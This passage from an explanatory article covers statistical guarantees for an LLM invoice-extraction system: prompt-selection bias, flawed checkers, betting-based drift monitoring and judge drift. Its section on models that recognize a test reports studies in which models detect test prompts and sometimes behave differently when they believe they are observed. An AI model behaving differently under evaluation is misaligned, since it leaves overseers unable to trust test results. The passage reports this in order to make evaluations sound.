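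Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient evaluation, states the assumption that the model is fixed before the test inputs are drawn, which selection violates. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh invoices. If there are none, the programmer can use a union bound. Allowing each of the 20 prompts an error probability of 0.05/20 lowers the one-sided bound for 95 successes from 0.898 to about 0.856, and the new bound holds whichever prompt the programmer picks.

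Testing on fresh invoices doesn't correct for an imperfect check if the programmer chooses the prompt whose outputs pass it most often. Suppose the check accepts 95% of valid outputs. Prompt A is right 90% of the time, and the check accepts 20% of its mistakes. Prompt B is right 85% of the time, but its mistakes are more plausible and the check accepts 60% of them. A passes on 87.5% of invoices and B on about 90%, so the programmer picks B, the worse prompt. Testing on more invoices makes this mistake more likely.

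### Models that recognize a test

A test measures f(s) for the prompts in the test. If a model can tell these prompts from real ones and behaves differently on them, the result doesn't apply to real work. The distance d between the test prompts and the real ones may then be close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

There is good evidence that models can often distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For all six, it separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

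The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they believe they are being observed or tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models behaved more as they thought their training required when they believed someone was observing their output. It also cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% with and without that belief, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual. Most of this research concerns safety tests. A model seems less likely to read an amount differently because it suspects a test, and a company can mostly avoid the question by drawing its test invoices from the real ones and using the same prompt.

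### Watching for a fall

Because so much can change, a company should keep checking a random sample of outputs. Suppose it wants to notice if the success rate of *extract* falls from 0.95 to 0.90. It can't just recalculate an ordinary test after every invoice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied such a test, with a nominal error rate of 5%, to streams of results in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

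A test based on betting avoids this. The monitor starts with a capital of 1. After each checked invoice, it multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.05 = 2 if *extract* was wrong and by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 if it was right. It raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20. If the failure rate is still 5%, the average factor is

0.05 · 2 + 0.95 · 0.947 = 1

so the capital doesn't grow on average. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, it then ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This holds however long the company watches and whenever it decides to stop.

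The factors are the same as in Wald's sequential test. In the preprint with the experiment on dependent agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues use this kind of test to certify that a system's success rate is above a given level. Detecting a fall in that rate only requires swapping successes and failures.

To see how fast the test works, we can follow the logarithm of the capital. At a failure rate of 10%, it grows per checked invoice by an average of

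0.1 · ln 2 + 0.9 · ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

The alarm threshold is ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so reaching it takes about 145 checked invoices, or slightly more because the last step usually overshoots the threshold. If a company processes 200 invoices a day and a clerk checks 20 of them, that is about seven working days.

That applies if the fall happened before monitoring started. While *extract* works well, the capital shrinks. After 1,000 checked invoices at the old rate, it is typically so low that the alarm takes about 950 more invoices to go off after the fall. A company can prevent this by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it drops below 1, but then a false alarm will eventually occur. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as this trade-off between false alarms and delay. With resets and an alarm threshold of 1,000 instead of 20, false alarms are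 on average at least 1,000 checked invoices apart, and the monitor detects the fall after about 330 invoices.

The test requires that each checked invoice's failure probability, given all earlier results, be at most 5% as long as nothing has changed. The results need not be independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example of a violation, in which one coin toss determines every result. Each result alone is a success with probability ½, but all of them are the same, so a test of whether the success rate exceeds ½ raises a false alarm half the time instead of 5% of the time. Ten blurred scans from one supplier, checked in a row, cause a milder form of this problem. Drawing the checked invoices at random from a large batch largely avoids it.

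If a model judge does the checking, the judge may change too. Li proposes having the judge score a fixed set of outputs with human labels at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so if the scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method identified an unannounced change of the judge's version in all 60 runs. When the judge was given a stricter prompt, the method identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge, so the company has to check the product again afterwards.

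### Where a guarantee with a date is enough

The probability p can be useful even though the inputs, the model and the attackers can all change the day after the test, because many decisions need only a figure that is right for a limited time and range of inputs. Pape and colleagues recommend treating results for hosted models as time-dependent and repeating the important ones.

The company can use the success rate to plan the clerks' work. With 200 invoices a day and a success rate of 0.95, the clerks can expect about 10 wrong results daily. If a new kind of invoice replaces up to a tenth of the total, the expected number rises to at most 29, so the company knows how many clerks it might need. To decide whether to accept an update, the company can run both versions on the same invoices before it switches.

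If the company logs the model version, prompt, time and output for each invoice, it can find the affected entries after an alarm and process them again. This works well for payments scheduled 30 days ahead, because a monitor that needs seven working days will usually raise the alarm before the money leaves the account. For payments that leave the same day, the alarm comes too late for about 1,450 invoices, of which about 145 are wrong instead of the usual 73.

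If a stranger writes the input and one mistake could ruin the company, even a recent average success rate is not enough. Ordinary code or a human approver has to limit each payment.
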